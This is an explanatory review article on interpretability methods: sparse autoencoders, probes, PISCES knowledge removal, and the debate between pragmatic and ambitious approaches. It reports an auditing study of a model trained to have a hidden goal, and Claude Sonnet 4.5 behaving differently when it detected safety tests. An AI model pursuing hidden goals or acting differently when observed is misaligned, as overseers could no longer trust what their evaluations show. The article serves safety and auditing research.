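An interpretation could pass all these tests and still be no more useful than a simpler method. An SAE may be unnecessary when researchers know what they want to detect. In the hallucination tests by Dubanowska and colleagues, a linear probe on the raw activations outperformed a classifier that used SAE features. Barez and colleagues likewise suggest that methods trained on labels may be more reliable when researchers have a specific concept in mind.

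The review also reports that simple prompts often control a model's behavior better than methods that alter its activations. It cites a test of AI agents that investigate other models, in which tools for reading activations gave the agents no clear benefit over questioning the models and studying their answers.

SAEs have been more useful for removing knowledge. The PISCES method uses an SAE to find features related to a concept, such as biological toxins, and locates the weights that activate them. It then edits those weights to reverse the features' contribution. According to the review, this reduced accuracy on the unwanted concept to near chance, preserved the model's general abilities, and damaged other knowledge less than competing methods did. Certain prompts might still elicit some of the removed knowledge from the edited model.

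SAEs should also have an advantage when nobody knows what to look for. Testing this requires a problem whose answer the investigators don't know. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it using different techniques. This kind of test can compare SAEs directly with interviewing the model or searching its training data.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

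Researchers disagree about how much these weaknesses matter because they want different things from interpretability. As Barez and colleagues summarize their position, Nanda and colleagues (2025) take a pragmatic approach. They want researchers to choose tasks that can be tested on today's models and are likely to help make future ones safe, and to use whatever method works best, even if it doesn't involve examining the model's internals.

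Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, behaved differently when it detected signs of a safety test. Anthropic's researchers found a steering vector that suppressed this awareness, which let them study how the model behaved without it. They did not need to fully explain how the model recognized tests. For a pragmatist, it may not matter that two SAEs share only 42% of their features if both work equally well for the task.

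Leo Gao (2025) defends the ambitious approach, which aims to reverse-engineer a model's computations completely. The argument is that partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden fault, especially in more capable future systems. If a team has examined 30% of a model's computations and found nothing deceptive, the deception could be in the other 70%. Unstable features and rival explanations are serious problems for this purpose, because an auditor cannot prove that something is absent by searching an incomplete or arbitrary list. Gao proposes starting with lenient measures of success and adopting stricter ones as methods improve. He accepts that current tools fall far short of full understanding. The tools also require a lot of computing. Training a set of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 9B, a small model by current standards, took about 3,844 hours on high-end H100 chips.

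The pragmatic approach is more convincing for claims that researchers can test directly, such as the claim that a steering vector reduces a particular behavior. But the test may not resemble later use. Steering vectors often work less well on related tasks, and the hallucination detectors that seemed useful on one dataset performed close to chance on another.

The ambitious approach is better suited to claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, but no current method can support such a claim for a large language model. Some researchers are trying to make complete understanding more achievable by designing models with sparse weights or features from the start, so there is less to reverse-engineer. It is unclear whether this will be enough.

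The disagreement is prominent enough to shape the field's meetings. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, describes a program designed to encourage debate between the two sides. The previous workshop in the series attracted more than 600 people. Barez and colleagues, who do not choose a side, write that the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer remains largely untested. They recommend using interpretability alongside tests of behavior and other safeguards.
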